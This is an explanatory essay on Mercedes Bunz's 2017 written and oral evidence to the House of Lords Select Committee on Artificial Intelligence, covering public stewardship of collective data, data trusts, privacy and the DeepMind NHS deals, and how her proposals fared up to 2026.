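# Mercedes Bunz's evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (2017)

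## The 2017 inquiry and Bunz's part in it

In the autumn of 2017 Mercedes Bunz, a scholar of digital culture at the University of Westminster, told the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that organisations, which had long used data to manage information, could now use AI to produce new knowledge from large collections of it. She argued that the British state held some of the best collections, especially in health and transport, and should therefore take responsibility for building such collections, looking after them and opening them to researchers and businesses in the public interest.

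The House of Lords is the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. It does much of its policy work through select committees, small cross-party groups of members appointed to study a subject, question experts and publish a report with recommendations to the Government. The recommendations are not binding, but ministers normally respond in writing and the House debates the report. When the House debated the AI committee's report on 19 November 2018, the astronomer Lord Rees called it "timely and balanced" (House of Lords, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, 2018).

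The House of Lords appointed the thirteen members of the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 29 June 2017 for a single inquiry, "to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in artificial intelligence". Lord Clement-Jones chaired the committee, which had until 31 March 2018 to report. The House of Lords' *Call for evidence* (2017), issued on 19 July, invited anyone to answer eleven questions in writing and requested practical examples in no more than six sides of A4. Some questions were very broad, such as whether the excitement about AI was warranted, who was gaining most and least from it, and when it was acceptable for nobody to be able to see how a system reached its result. Question 7, the closest to Bunz's subject, was about the "data-based monopolies of some large corporations" and how to manage data for the public good.

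Submissions were due by 6 September. The committee decided which to accept as evidence and published those online, each with a reference number. By October it had 207, from companies such as Microsoft and IBM, research institutes, and the governments of Canada and Japan (House of Lords, *Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee publishes written evidence*). The committee's report, *AI in the UK* (House of Lords, 2018), gives the final total as 223. Between October and December the members also questioned 57 witnesses in person over 22 sessions. Such sessions are open to the public, and Parliament streams them and publishes word-for-word transcripts. Witnesses can correct the transcript or send more written evidence afterwards. The members also visited companies and laboratories, including DeepMind, and had a lesson in programming a neural network.

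The inquiry ended with the House of Lords committee's report, published on 16 April 2018, which proposed five principles for an ethical code and made a long list of recommendations. Its footnotes cite the evidence behind particular statements, using "AIC" numbers for written submissions and "Q" numbers for exchanges at hearings, so readers can see how the committee used each witness's evidence. Bunz's submission is AIC0048, and the hearing at which she spoke covers questions 55 to 64.

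### Bunz before the inquiry

Bunz had come to the subject through media studies and journalism. She studied philosophy, art history and media studies in Berlin and Weimar and wrote a thesis on the history of the internet, according to the digital conference re:publica. She moved to London in 2009 to be the Guardian's technology reporter, according to meson press, a publishing house she co-founded. By 2017 she was a senior lecturer at the University of Westminster's Communication and Media Research Institute (CAMRI), where she taught multimedia journalism and social media. She also sat on a British Standards Institution working group on the internet of things, meaning everyday objects with sensors and a network connection. She is now Professor of Digital Culture and Society at King's College London. Her King's profile, *Professor Mercedes Bunz*, describes research on how digital technology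 "transforms knowledge and with it power", a description that also fits her earlier work.

Two of her books lead up to the evidence. One of them, *The Silent Revolution*, appeared in German in 2012 and in English in 2014. Its subtitle states its thesis, that digitalisation transforms knowledge, work, journalism and politics without making much noise. The German subtitle has "algorithms" where the English has "digitalization", which makes it easier to see the point about expertise, that software takes on the knowledge work by which journalists and other trained professionals make their living. The abstract of *Submission to House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Bunz, 2017) starts from the same idea, saying that AI programs "take over knowledge tasks and even make decisions".

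The second book, *The Internet of Things*, which she wrote with her Westminster colleague Graham Meikle, turned her attention to data. In *Dr Mercedes Bunz presents AI research* (2017), a notice about her appearance in Parliament, CAMRI traced her evidence to the research for that book, which had persuaded her that datasets had begun to play a new role. "Data is not just managed anymore," she said there. In the same year she and L. Janciute wrote a paper for the institute on what AI and the internet of things meant for British policy makers, so she was already addressing government when the committee asked for evidence. The four proposals in her submission all aim to get large, good datasets made and shared in Britain so that the country would depend less on American products.

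### Training data, the GDPR and data trusts

The technique behind her claim is machine learning. In ordinary software, a programmer writes each rule the computer follows. In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies examples, called training data, and a procedure for adjusting the program to fit them. To learn to spot a disease on eye scans, for example, a program is given thousands of scans with doctors' diagnoses attached. It produces a diagnosis for each scan, compares it with the doctors' answer and adjusts its internal settings slightly so that the next result is closer. After enough rounds, the program can handle scans that were not among the examples. In a neural network, the kind of program behind most of the excitement at the time, the internal settings are the weights and thresholds of many simple units arranged in layers.

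The program found a pattern in the whole collection of scans without being told what the disease looks like. A handful of scans would not have been enough. Data can "create" knowledge in this sense, which is also why its size and quality matter so much. The committee expected the demand for data to continue, and in its report it attributed the recent progress of AI to more data, more computing power and better algorithms.

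Much of that data is about people, and in 2017 the law on it was changing. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on information that relates to individuals, was to apply from 25 May 2018, and the UK planned to keep to it regardless of Brexit. Among other things, the GDPR requires organisations to assess the risks before they start high-risk profiling, and gives people new rights over decisions that computers make about them. The Data Protection Bill, then before Parliament, was to put matching rules into British law and add others, such as a criminal offence of re-identifying people in anonymised data. Bunz's one remark about the Bill was that companies want to sell an AI product in many countries, so a law in line with the EU's "helps more than it hinders".

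One of the new rights was data portability. A person can ask a company for their personal data, free of charge and in a machine-readable form, and take it to a competitor. This is meant to make switching services easier. The right covers only data that the person provided, and only where the company processes it automatically based on consent or a contract.

The Hall-Pesenti Review was also new, published on 15 October 2017, sixteen days before the hearing. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, then chief executive of BenevolentAI, led it for the Government, with civil servants as staff. Their brief was to work out how Britain could become the best place in the world for businesses developing AI, and they made 18 recommendations on skills, research, adoption and data.

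One of the 18 was the data trust. Hall and Pesenti meant "a set of relationships underpinned by a repeatable framework", which is looser than the institution with trustees that the name suggests. Organisations could adopt standard terms whenever they wanted to share data, instead of negotiating each deal from scratch. Other people who wrote to the committee used the same name for co-operative bodies that members of the public could join and help to run. The committee noticed the difference, but its report confused the two. One sentence credits Hall and Pesenti with the co-operative version, but its footnote cites written evidence from University College London and two others. In the next paragraph, the committee complains that under the actual proposal people would have no say over the trusts that held their data.

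### The hearing of 31 October 2017

The deadline for written evidence had passed more than five weeks before the review appeared, so the hearing was the natural place for Bunz to comment on it. All thirteen committee members attended. Bunz shared the panel with Elizabeth Denham and Sandra Wachter. Denham, the Information Commissioner, headed the office that enforces UK data protection law and had done a similar job in Canada. Wachter was a lawyer and researcher in data ethics at the Oxford Internet Institute.

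The transcript, in the House of Lords' *Oral evidence* volume for the inquiry, is dated Tuesday 31 October 2017. The CAMRI notice gives the day of Bunz's evidence as "this Tuesday", which is consistent with that date.

Lord Clement-Jones opened by asking who should own data. Bunz answered first and said that the three witnesses approached data from different sides but were not opposed to one another. Denham and Wachter spoke mostly about the person whose data it is, while Bunz spoke about what she called collective data, records pooled from many people or events. The questions then covered the review, the Bill, access to data for small firms, the public good, privacy, opaque algorithms and prejudice, and ended with a request for the single most important recommendation. Bunz answered all of them. Baroness Grender quoted a suggestion from Bunz's written submission and asked her whether it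 was strong enough.

The three witnesses were polite about the review, but each found something different lacking. Denham found very little in it about data protection. Wachter thought that its call for more scientific and technical research left out the humanities and social sciences. Bunz called it "an excellent first step" and thought it unfair to criticise a review aimed at industry for not being something else. But she wanted governments to tackle data trusts internationally, since the EU was working on something similar. She also objected that Hall and Pesenti had divided responsibility for data among several bodies, including Denham's office, the Alan Turing Institute and a proposed AI council, without asking anyone to co-ordinate them.

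The committee treated Bunz, a former reporter, as a witness on data and did not ask her about journalism. It had heard from working journalists about press coverage of AI at an earlier session.

### Where the committee cited her

CAMRI's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee*, which the institute posted two days after the report came out, claims that the committee cited "extensive work in this field" by Bunz on pages 28 to 30, 43 and 90. The page numbers are right, and those pages have seven footnotes to her evidence.

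| Page | Footnote | Evidence | Point in the text | Others in the footnote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 69 | Oral, Q56 | Custody and control of data are better established in law than ownership | Five |
| 29 | 76 | Written | The Government and public bodies have a wide range of datasets | Five |
| 30 | 79 | Written | Datasets are expensive to create | None |
| 30 | 86 | Written | Data portability alone will not produce large datasets | None |
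| 43 | 147 | Written | The Government could release datasets that represent the whole population | Two |
| 43 | 149 | Written | The Government should give guidance on creating datasets, to reduce bias | None |
| 90 | 397 | Oral, Q56 | Data is controlled more than owned, and processing adds to its value | One |

Five of the seven footnotes cite one short submission, the other two cite a single question at the hearing, and none cites her books or articles, so "extensive work" is too generous a description.

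The two footnotes to oral evidence also match what Bunz said rather loosely. It was Denham who preferred "custody and control" to ownership, and Wachter agreed. Bunz first said that the state should have a responsibility in owning data, and she said that ownership was not the point only when Viscount Ridley pressed her. Ridley, not Bunz, described data gaining value at each stage, as it passes from the patient to the NHS and on to a company. According to the House of Lords transcript, Bunz said that one person's data is often not worth much and that the value lies in the collection. The committee used that point on page 90, directly after the footnoted sentence.

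Her written evidence, one of 223 submissions, fared better. The committee named her in the body of the House of Lords report and set out her points on the cost of datasets, the limits of portability and the need for guidance against bias, without relying on any other witness.

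## Why she wanted the state to look after collective data

Bunz argued that the state should look after collective data because AI creates new information, pooled records are valuable, and the state's data is of high quality. She told the committee that the state's collections covered fewer people than Google's or Facebook's, but she thought them much more valuable because the data was so good.

Her example was the work of Moorfields Eye Hospital with DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. It supports the claim about new information fairly well. According to DeepMind's *A major milestone for the treatment of eye disease* (2018), a system trained on the hospital's scans could recommend the right referral for more than 50 eye diseases as accurately as leading specialists. But "creates" is a strong word for a system that matches specialists. It makes existing expertise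 available faster, which matters to a hospital that takes over 1,000 such scans a day.

Bunz used the low value of single records as an argument against paying people for their data. To pay a patient, the NHS has to know which record is theirs, and that is hard to combine with anonymity. The Confederation of British Industry (CBI), an employers' organisation, went much further in its written evidence. The House of Lords report quotes it as saying that data "has no intrinsic value in its raw sense" and that the value comes from expertise in processing it. On this view, the NHS supplies raw material that companies make valuable, and companies that pay to build and maintain datasets have a right to a return.

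The Moorfields project partly supports the CBI. The hospital's data was good enough for treating patients but not for machine learning, so DeepMind had to clean and label it first. But DeepMind's expertise would have been no use without the scans. Hugh Harvey, a radiologist and AI researcher, told the committee that IBM had paid $1 billion for Merge Healthcare, an American company, and had gained the records of five to six million patients. The price was for a whole business, so it cannot be divided into a price per patient, but it suggests that buyers value records they have not yet processed. The party that processes the data also does not have to keep the result. Moorfields owns the improved database as a non-commercial public asset, and by August 2018 its researchers had used it for nine other studies.

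Bunz's weakest premise concerns the quality of the state's data. Many NHS records were still on paper in 2017. Harvey called medical data "very chaotic at source", and Julian Huppert, who chaired an independent panel reviewing DeepMind's health work, said the public wrongly imagined the NHS as one institution with all its data in one place. The state's data could have formed a great collection, but it was spread over hundreds of organisations in formats that often did not match. This strengthens her case for putting someone in charge, but also means the work would cost more than she suggested at the hearing.

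### From ownership to a duty

At first Bunz meant state ownership, as she confirmed when Lord Clement-Jones asked. She dropped the word when Viscount Ridley asked why the NHS should own the data rather than the patient or the company. "It is not ownership", she said. She said the NHS and the state had a responsibility to process data so that researchers, and perhaps businesses, could do more with it. This is a better position than her first, because a hospital can have a duty to keep its scans in usable form whoever owns them. But an owner can refuse a request for data or set a price, and Bunz did not say who would have that power if nobody owned the data.

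Denham preferred to speak of custody and control. She said that a doctor arguably owns the record of an appointment but that the patient should still have a say in its use. Wachter said that data protection law exists to protect people, not data. Later in the hearing she also insisted on consent, saying that she might give her data to a researcher she trusted but would always keep the right to change her mind.

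Consent that can be withdrawn is hard to apply to a large collection of data. *Automated analysis of retinal imaging using machine learning techniques for computer vision* (De Fauw, Keane and colleagues, 2017), the published plan for the Moorfields research, shows why. Hospital staff removed the data of patients who had already objected to sharing, but they did not ask the others for consent. DeepMind would receive nothing that identified a patient, and the plan relied on official guidance that explicit consent is not generally required in such cases. DeepMind would destroy the data when the agreement ended but keep the algorithms. A patient who objected after the training could at best prevent later uses of their scan, since the algorithms would already have learned from it.

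The committee had also begun with ownership but came to prefer the term "data control", as it explains in paragraph 62 of its report. Its main illustration came from another witness, Olivier Thereaux of the Open Data Institute. The record of a phone call is about the caller, the person who answered and the companies that connected them, so no one of them can easily own it. This example also supports Bunz's case, because it shows that even a single record can be collective. But "control" covers only who holds data and decides about it, whereas Bunz wanted the holder to have a duty to do something with it.

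### Different rules for health and transport

Lord Levene asked how to manage data for the public good, and Bunz objected to looking for a single answer. She compared health records with data from her Oyster card, the smartcard for London's public transport. Some data might go to the highest bidder, she said, but health data should go to the most interesting research. In paragraph 83 of its report, the committee also rejected a "one-size-fits-all" approach to public sector data, without naming her or anyone else.

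The Oyster card is an awkward example, though. A history of someone's journeys can reveal where they live and work, so it may need as much protection as some health records. The transport data that witnesses praised to the committee was Transport for London's live information on bus and tube departures, which is about vehicles. The committee separates personal data from other data at the start of its chapter on the subject, and that distinction is more useful here than the one between health and transport.

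Under her rule, somebody would also have to decide which research is the most interesting and what counts as the public good. Wachter said that there was no definition, and Lord Swinfen then asked the witnesses for one. Denham suggested starting with decisions under freedom of information law, which already weigh the public interest in releasing or withholding a document. Lord Hollick then asked whether Denham's office judged if the public was getting enough in return when a company received data. She replied that her office considered the public interest when it assessed fairness, but that the broader question was one for the whole country to discuss. Bunz did not propose a procedure for making such decisions.

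### Anonymity in a large collection

Privacy is the main objection to pooling, because a collection that is more useful to researchers is also more useful to anyone who wants to find out about the people in it. The usual protection is anonymisation, which means removing names, addresses and other identifying details. A set of x-rays without names can still show how a disease develops. But someone may be able to identify a person by comparing the remaining details with another dataset, and Thereaux warned the committee that AI is extremely good at this. Removing more details lowers the risk but makes the data less useful.

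Denham thought the question was whether anonymisation was sufficient, and she was impatient with the claim that perfect anonymisation does not exist. The committee agreed with her in paragraph 72, which says that anonymisation offers "an acceptable level of security and privacy" for most purposes, provided that the methods keep up with AI. It did not say which purposes were the exceptions. The new offence in the Data Protection Bill may deter people from re-identifying data, but it does not make re-identification any harder.

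Bunz accepted that data can never be fully anonymous and put her hopes in what she called "differentiated privacy", usually known as differential privacy. A survey technique called randomised response shows how it works. Suppose researchers want to know how many people in a group have an illness that few would admit to. Each person tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

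If 30% of the group have the illness, the truthful half of the answers contributes 15 percentage points of "yes" and the random half contributes 25:

½ × 30% + ½ × 50% = 40%

The researchers see that 40% of the answers are "yes". They know how the coins work, so they subtract 25 and double the remaining 15 to recover the 30%. Yet they learn little about any one person, since anyone who said "yes" can attribute the answer to the coin. Someone with the illness says "yes" three times out of four and someone without it one time out of four, so a "yes" raises the probability that this person is ill from 30% to about 56%.

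Differential privacy turns this into a general guarantee that changing one person's record will change the probability of any result by no more than a fixed factor, e^ε. In the coin example the factor is 3, so ε is about 1.1. A smaller ε gives better protection but adds more random error. In a group of 1,000 the coins typically shift the estimate by two or three percentage points, and in a group of a million by less than a tenth of a point. Large collections can therefore give their members more protection for the same accuracy, an argument for pooling that Bunz did not make.

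Wachter described the method as letting researchers query a database instead of giving them the data. A trusted holder keeps the true records and adds a small random error to each answer. Without that error, someone could ask how many patients in a town have the illness, ask again with one person left out, and tell from the difference whether that person has it.

Her description also shows a limit to Bunz's hope of getting datasets published. Differential privacy works best for counts and averages. A company that wants to teach a program to read eye scans needs the scans themselves, and enough random change to hide each patient would probably hide the disease as well. Developers can add the randomness during training instead, which makes the program somewhat less accurate, but someone still has to be trusted to hold the original scans.

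### What the two hospitals shared

When Bunz praised the Moorfields project, she said that DeepMind had received the data of 1.6 million patients from the hospital, and added, "We want more of that." That figure is from DeepMind's deal with the Royal Free, a London NHS trust that had passed patient records to the company without anonymising them. Denham gave the figure for the Royal Free later in the hearing, and Box 8 on page 90 of the House of Lords report does the same.

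Moorfields shared about one million eye scans, which DeepMind (2016) described as anonymised, with some information about each patient's condition and treatment. The research plan by De Fauw and colleagues also gives a figure of about a million examinations, and one patient may have had several. Hospital staff removed the identifying details before the transfer. When they checked the result, they found that their usual software could miss some details in a small number of cases, so DeepMind helped write a second program to delete them. A second set of scans kept each patient's visits linked, to show how a disease progressed, but replaced dates with the number of weeks since the first visit. The contract also banned DeepMind from linking the data to other datasets or trying to identify patients, according to *Protecting Data Privacy in the Age of AI-Enabled Ophthalmology*, whose authors include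 the doctor who led the project at Moorfields.

The Royal Free deal had few of these safeguards. It was meant to test Streams, an app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury and does not use AI. The Information Commissioner's Office, which Denham headed, announced in *Royal Free* (2017) that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act, partly because it had not adequately informed patients. At the hearing, Denham added that the trust had not consulted her office or assessed the privacy risks beforehand. According to the Court of Appeal judgment in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (Sharp, Davies and Dingemans, 2024), there was a single large transfer of data in October 2015, then a live feed until 29 September 2017, a month before Bunz spoke.

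So Bunz praised the careful deal and mistakenly gave it the number from the unlawful one. Her argument does not depend on the number. But the Royal Free case is a problem for her, because she wanted to rely on the NHS to look after data, and the Royal Free, which broke the law, was part of the NHS. Similar doubts remained in June 2026, when the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found in *Rewiring the state* that the Government was falling short of the information security needed for public trust.

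Andrew Prismall sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million patients, whose records were useful to DeepMind as a collection. Claims Journal (2024) reports that the High Court threw out the claim because he had no prospect of showing that every patient had suffered a misuse of private information, and that the Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal in December 2024.

### Who would be the steward

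Bunz responded to the division of responsibility in the Hall-Pesenti Review by proposing "central stewardship", a phrase she took from a British Academy review. Wachter liked the idea of one body with the authority, expertise and money to manage data, as long as individuals kept control of their own. They had a good argument in the NHS, where hospital trusts were each making their own arrangements with companies, as Nicola Perrin of the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, confirmed to the committee. The committee noted that some of these companies might have far more experienced negotiators, and asked for a national framework for sharing NHS data by the end of 2018.

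The committee proposed in paragraph 82 that the public be given a voice in data trusts, which it lacked, through regular consultation, representatives or some other means. Bunz had not asked for this in 2017, when she spoke as if the state would act for the public without needing to consult it. By October 2024, she had told another Lords committee, in *Addressing the barriers to scaling creative AI in the UK*, that a data steward should steer each trust and also act as an ombudsman for the people represented in the data.

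The committee gave the job of guiding data trusts to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a new government body that started work in 2018. In September 2023 Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board* reported that the Government had dissolved the centre's independent board without announcing it. The following February, *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* announced a new name, chosen to reflect a mission of helping organisations to adopt AI responsibly. In January 2025 the unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* explained that its staff were moving to three other government teams. Their work continued, but the centre no longer existed as a separate organisation. The AI Council was never likely to replace it, since the committee described the council as an industry body and wanted it to work on telling consumers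 when companies were using AI.

In her 2024 evidence Bunz called for a "British Library of Data". The Government now has a National Data Library, but it is much smaller than its name suggests. It is a new version of data.gov.uk, the Government's open data website, and it links to data that other public bodies publish "rather than holding it centrally" (Lanman and Panayotova, *The National Data Library*, 2026). Lanman and Panayotova had cut the share of broken links from over 30% to about 7%. In October 2026 a Conservative MP asked how many datasets researchers and companies had obtained through the library, and how long they had waited. The minister replied that the library lists over 46,000 datasets and that most are open to anyone at once (Spencer and Peacock, *Research*, 2026). For the few that need a licence, the library directs people to the publisher and does not track what happens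 next.

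## Building public datasets to compete with large US companies

Bunz told the committee in written evidence in 2017 that the UK needed "a strategy to actively create big data", especially in healthcare, transport, science and education. She wanted the Government to have new datasets made, whereas the National Data Library helps people find existing ones.

Bunz used ImageNet to show how much work it takes to build a dataset. ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labelled pictures that researchers use to train programs to recognise objects. She said it "employed at its peak 48,940 people in 167 countries" to sort the pictures. These people were employed only in a loose sense, as they did small paid tasks online, but their work was necessary because the programs learn from the labels. Medical datasets cost more to label because only a specialist can say what is wrong with an eye, while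 almost anyone can label a picture of a dog.

ImageNet supports her case in another way. A university team built it and shared it with other researchers, and in 2012 a program trained on it at the University of Toronto set off the boom in neural networks. A year later Google bought the Toronto team's company. A shared dataset can move a whole field forward, but the country or institution that pays for it may not keep the benefit.

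Other witnesses confirmed that opening the existing data would not be enough. Kriti Sharma of Sage, a business software company, said that about 55% of small businesses still used pen and paper, spreadsheets or fragmented datasets. The Charities Aid Foundation complained that the data charities needed was often locked away in government and companies, and was inconsistent where they could get it. Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency, had plenty of labelled data but not enough computing power to develop AI with it, a difficulty that Bunz's proposals did not address.

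### One person's records at a time

Lord Giddens asked the witnesses how to improve access to data for researchers and small firms and how to prevent monopolies. According to UK Parliament's transcript, Wachter answered that monopolies were a matter for competition law, but that data portability could help. For example, she could ask Google for all her data, have Google delete it, and take it to a competitor, perhaps a small one. She said this would increase competition "without the need to regulate all that".

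Bunz welcomed data portability in her written evidence but thought that on its own it "will not be sufficient" to build a dataset from which anyone could produce new knowledge or start a business. If one person in a hundred transferred their records, for example, a company that wanted a million people's records would have to approach 100 million, more than the population of Britain. A start-up also needs a working service before anyone has a reason to bring it data, and it may need the data to build the service. Large companies don't have this problem because their existing users supply data that improves the product and attracts more users.

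The right also does not cover the records that interested Bunz most, because it requires consent or a contract, and NHS hospitals generally do not rely on either when they treat patients.

Wachter's argument works better for services that people already use. Since 13 January 2018, UK banks have had to share a customer's financial data with other companies, such as makers of budgeting apps, if the customer agrees. The committee liked this scheme, Open Banking, and wanted similar ones outside finance. A budgeting app can be useful with just one customer's data, but a program that reads eye scans needs data from thousands of patients. The Data Transfer Initiative's *AI & Data Portability* applies Wachter's reasoning to today's AI services, which accumulate information about their users over time and so become harder to leave.

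Wachter's second suggestion was closer to Bunz's own. A trusted third party could hold data, as biobanks hold medical samples, and give access to researchers whose projects had passed an ethics committee. The researchers would have to publish their results. Bunz replied that some of this already existed, in the Administrative Data Research Network for academics and in schemes such as DigitalHealth London for start-ups working with the NHS. She wanted more such schemes.

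### Her four proposals and the committee's answers

Bunz made four proposals in the abstract of her submission. The committee covered access to data in paragraphs 63 to 88 of its report, and its recommendations there compare with hers as follows.

| Bunz's proposal | The committee's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A national strategy for creating large, high-quality datasets | Public bodies should release data where appropriate and digitise their records in compatible formats (paragraph 84) | Adapted |
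| Choosing the sectors where new datasets are most desirable | No choice of sectors; release data "for which there is demand" (paragraph 85) | Left out |
| Incentives for businesses to open and share their datasets | Data trusts, and incentives to create tools for sharing (paragraphs 82 and 87) | Adapted |
| Data sovereignty, to reduce dependence on US products | Concern that small firms cannot compete with US companies (paragraph 83), but nothing on national dependence | Left out |

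The committee adopted none of the four in the form she had proposed. It came closest on the first, since turning paper records into consistent digital ones is a way of making a dataset. But digitising only captures what the records already contain. Bunz wanted somebody to decide first which datasets the country needed, and the committee quoted her list of four sectors without choosing any. The committee's model was Transport for London, which had released its data through a single point of access, with conditions on use. That is a good way to distribute data that an organisation already produces every day.

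On the third proposal, the committee wanted the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to encourage new tools for sharing data, but such tools don't give a company a reason to share. A company with a valuable dataset has an obvious reason to keep it to itself, and the CBI and others opposed interference with contracts. Open Banking avoided this problem by requiring the banks to share.

The committee treated the power of US companies as a problem of competition. Some witnesses denied that there was a problem. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that there were no "data-based monopolies", because someone who gives data to one company can also give it to another. The committee was more worried, and in paragraph 129 it asked the Government and the Competition and Markets Authority to review how the large companies used data. It welcomed these companies' investment in Britain,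 but was concerned for British start-ups. Bunz worried instead about the country's dependence on foreign products, which could continue even if several American companies competed fiercely to supply them.

### Buying back what the NHS gave away

Mike Lynch, who founded the software company Autonomy, agreed with Bunz that public data was valuable but drew a different conclusion. He told the committee that "data is everything in machine learning" and called the movement for open data "a rather academic debate". He argued that if the NHS gave unique records to AI companies for free, those companies could build systems the NHS needed and then hold it "to ransom" over the price. He wanted the Government to treat such records as strategic and insist on "favoured nation pricing", meaning the NHS would never pay more for the product than the supplier's other customers.

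This is a serious objection to Bunz's enthusiasm for the Moorfields project. The CBI replied that a company's use of data does not stop anyone else from using it, but this only partly answers the objection. The hospital still has its scans after DeepMind copies them, but it cannot easily build a second system without DeepMind's engineers. In 2018 DeepMind promised that Moorfields could use the finished product free for an initial five years if it passed clinical trials. That is a better deal than Lynch feared, but it does not settle the terms after those five years.

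In paragraph 88, the committee took up part of his argument. It recommended that the Information Commissioner's Office and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation help public bodies estimate the value of their data so that they could negotiate fairly with companies. It also recommended giving the office powers to review the terms of large data deals. It did not recommend favoured nation pricing. When the committee asked two ministers about the value of public and personal data, they did not answer.

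A valuation would help a hospital that is selling access to its records, but it would be much less help to a hospital that already depends on a supplier. A privacy regulator was also an odd choice for the task, because it has no particular skill in pricing.

The NHS has since had a related problem with the software that connects its data. In June 2026 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged the Government to use a 2027 break clause in the NHS's contract with Palantir, an American data company, and find a British supplier or build a replacement. UK Parliament's *MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) reports the MPs' view that nobody should regard such dependence as inevitable. The case shows that owning the data gives the NHS little independence if somebody else owns the software needed to use it. It does not prove Lynch right,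 because Palantir did not need free NHS records to get into this position.

### The forecast about language

Bunz also told Lord Giddens that the competition was "nearly decided" in natural language processing, the technology computers use to handle speech and writing. She said Google, Facebook, Microsoft and IBM had spent so much on collections of language data that British research could no longer compete. She thought Britain still had a good chance in health and transport, because there was "no easy monopoly" in those fields.

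Bunz was mostly wrong about which companies would lead. In late 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic did not exist in 2017, and OpenAI, which she did not mention, was then a small research laboratory. Of the four companies she named, only Google is among these three, though Microsoft later invested heavily in OpenAI.

Bunz also wrongly expected the companies that had collections of language data to stay ahead because such collections were so hard to create. But a large language model learns mostly by predicting the next piece of a text. The text itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label it the way tens of thousands of people labelled ImageNet. Newcomers could also collect enormous amounts of text from the public web, which a witness quoted by UK Parliament exaggerated as "the whole of the internet". A private collection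 therefore gave less protection than Bunz expected, and the Center for Data Innovation was closer to the truth on this point in 2017. Its more recent paper, *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI* (Castro, 2026), argues that countries that restrict the use of public web data risk driving AI development elsewhere.

Her conclusion about Britain has held up better than her reasons. None of the three leaders is British-owned, though Google has a large part of its AI research in London because it bought DeepMind in 2014. There are also British entrants, including Locai Labs, which James Drayson founded in London in 2022. He described it to a parliamentary committee as a "foundational AI company" (UK Parliament), but it is not among the leaders.

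The use of web text to train language models weakened Bunz's case for curated data, at least for the first and largest stage of training. It weakened her case much less in medicine, because nobody can collect a million eye scans with reliable diagnoses from the web. Ministers still share her view of data quality. Lord Vallance, the science minister, told the Lords in May 2025 that "well-curated, properly understood datasets are crucial" for AI in public services, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But health was never as open to competition as she suggested. No single company owned the records, but in her own example, the company that knew how to use them was already part of Alphabet.

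### From data trusts to a national library

In its AI Sector Deal with industry, published in the same month as the committee's report, the Government proposed to work with companies on ways of managing data in data trusts. Bunz and Janciute (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things*, called the deal important but one-sided, because it promoted AI only from a business perspective. They wanted public bodies to gather and clean the data of the NHS, National Rail and the London Underground to attract AI developers. They wrote that the data should legally remain in the public domain, and that trusts "run by private businesses" were not an adequate way to achieve that.

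The Open Data Institute tested the idea for the Government in three pilots, which covered the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and city data in the London borough of Greenwich. It reported on them in April 2019. The pilots helped clarify how organisations might share data, but none concerned health records or was meant to produce a national dataset.

The Labour Party's manifesto of June 2024 promised a National Data Library, which, according to the ODI, would centralise existing research programmes and support the AI sector. Bunz proposed her "British Library of Data" four months later, so she cannot have inspired the promise. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 included the library and a recommendation to "incentivise and reward" researchers and companies that prepare private datasets and open them to others. This recommendation is nearly the same as Bunz's third proposal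 of 2017. Cuddeford (2025), who directs the research programme Smart Data Research UK, feared in *Private sector data and our AI future* that people would overlook this recommendation among the supercomputers and other eye-catching plans. Cuddeford gave much the same reason for it as Bunz had, that a few large companies with their own data would shut out smaller ones.

The library currently does not do what either Bunz or the action plan called for, because it only lists datasets that already exist.

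### What she told the Lords in 2024

Bunz proposed a library in her written evidence to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which was studying why British creative technology companies found it hard to grow. Her research group had worked with a fashion house that was trying out generative AI, and had also worked on a model trained on recordings of 15 British choirs to generate choral music.

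Bunz's main complaint was now legal uncertainty rather than the shortage of data. One project had spent £14,000 on legal fees, even though the people concerned had consented to the use of their data, because the legal status of the data, the model and its output was unclear. Privacy law and copyright apply differently to each of the three. Small companies, unlike Google, cannot leave such questions to their own lawyers, and Bunz thought this was one reason British firms sought the protection of large American ones.

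Consent had also become much more important to Bunz. In 2017 she had left the subject largely to Wachter, but by 2024 she was calling data collected with consent and held in data trusts "the best solution". Her view of trusts had changed less than this suggests, because her objection in 2018 was to trusts run by private businesses, and she now wanted a data steward in charge of each one. As a second-best she recommended letting people opt out, and cited Stability AI, a London company that had allowed artists to remove their work from the two billion images used to train one of its models. Artists made 40,000 requests and removed 80 million images, or 4%. Artists who didn't know about the training could not object to it, so the other 96% of images were not necessarily used with consent.

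The biggest change was in what she expected British companies to build. She wrote that most creative businesses did not need their own model and could fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples from their field. This gave curated data a new purpose after web text had become the main material for the first stage of training. A few choirs' recordings are far too little to build a general model but may be enough to adapt one. Fine-tuning also meant accepting that someone else, often an American company, would build the original model. She noted that Switzerland, Denmark and Sweden were investing in public computing or language models, and suggested that Britain's data might be worth more than its own supercomputer.

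She still saw data as a national asset that the Government had to turn into good datasets. She considered the library a long-term project and first wanted ministers to update the 2020 National Data Strategy for AI, offer companies legal guidance and set up a central platform, similar to Health Data Research UK, where companies could find data. When the Lords debated the committee's report in June 2025, Baroness Kidron also argued that money and computing power would not be enough unless the country valued its data (Hansard's *AI and Creative Technologies (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*).

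### Sovereignty without much data

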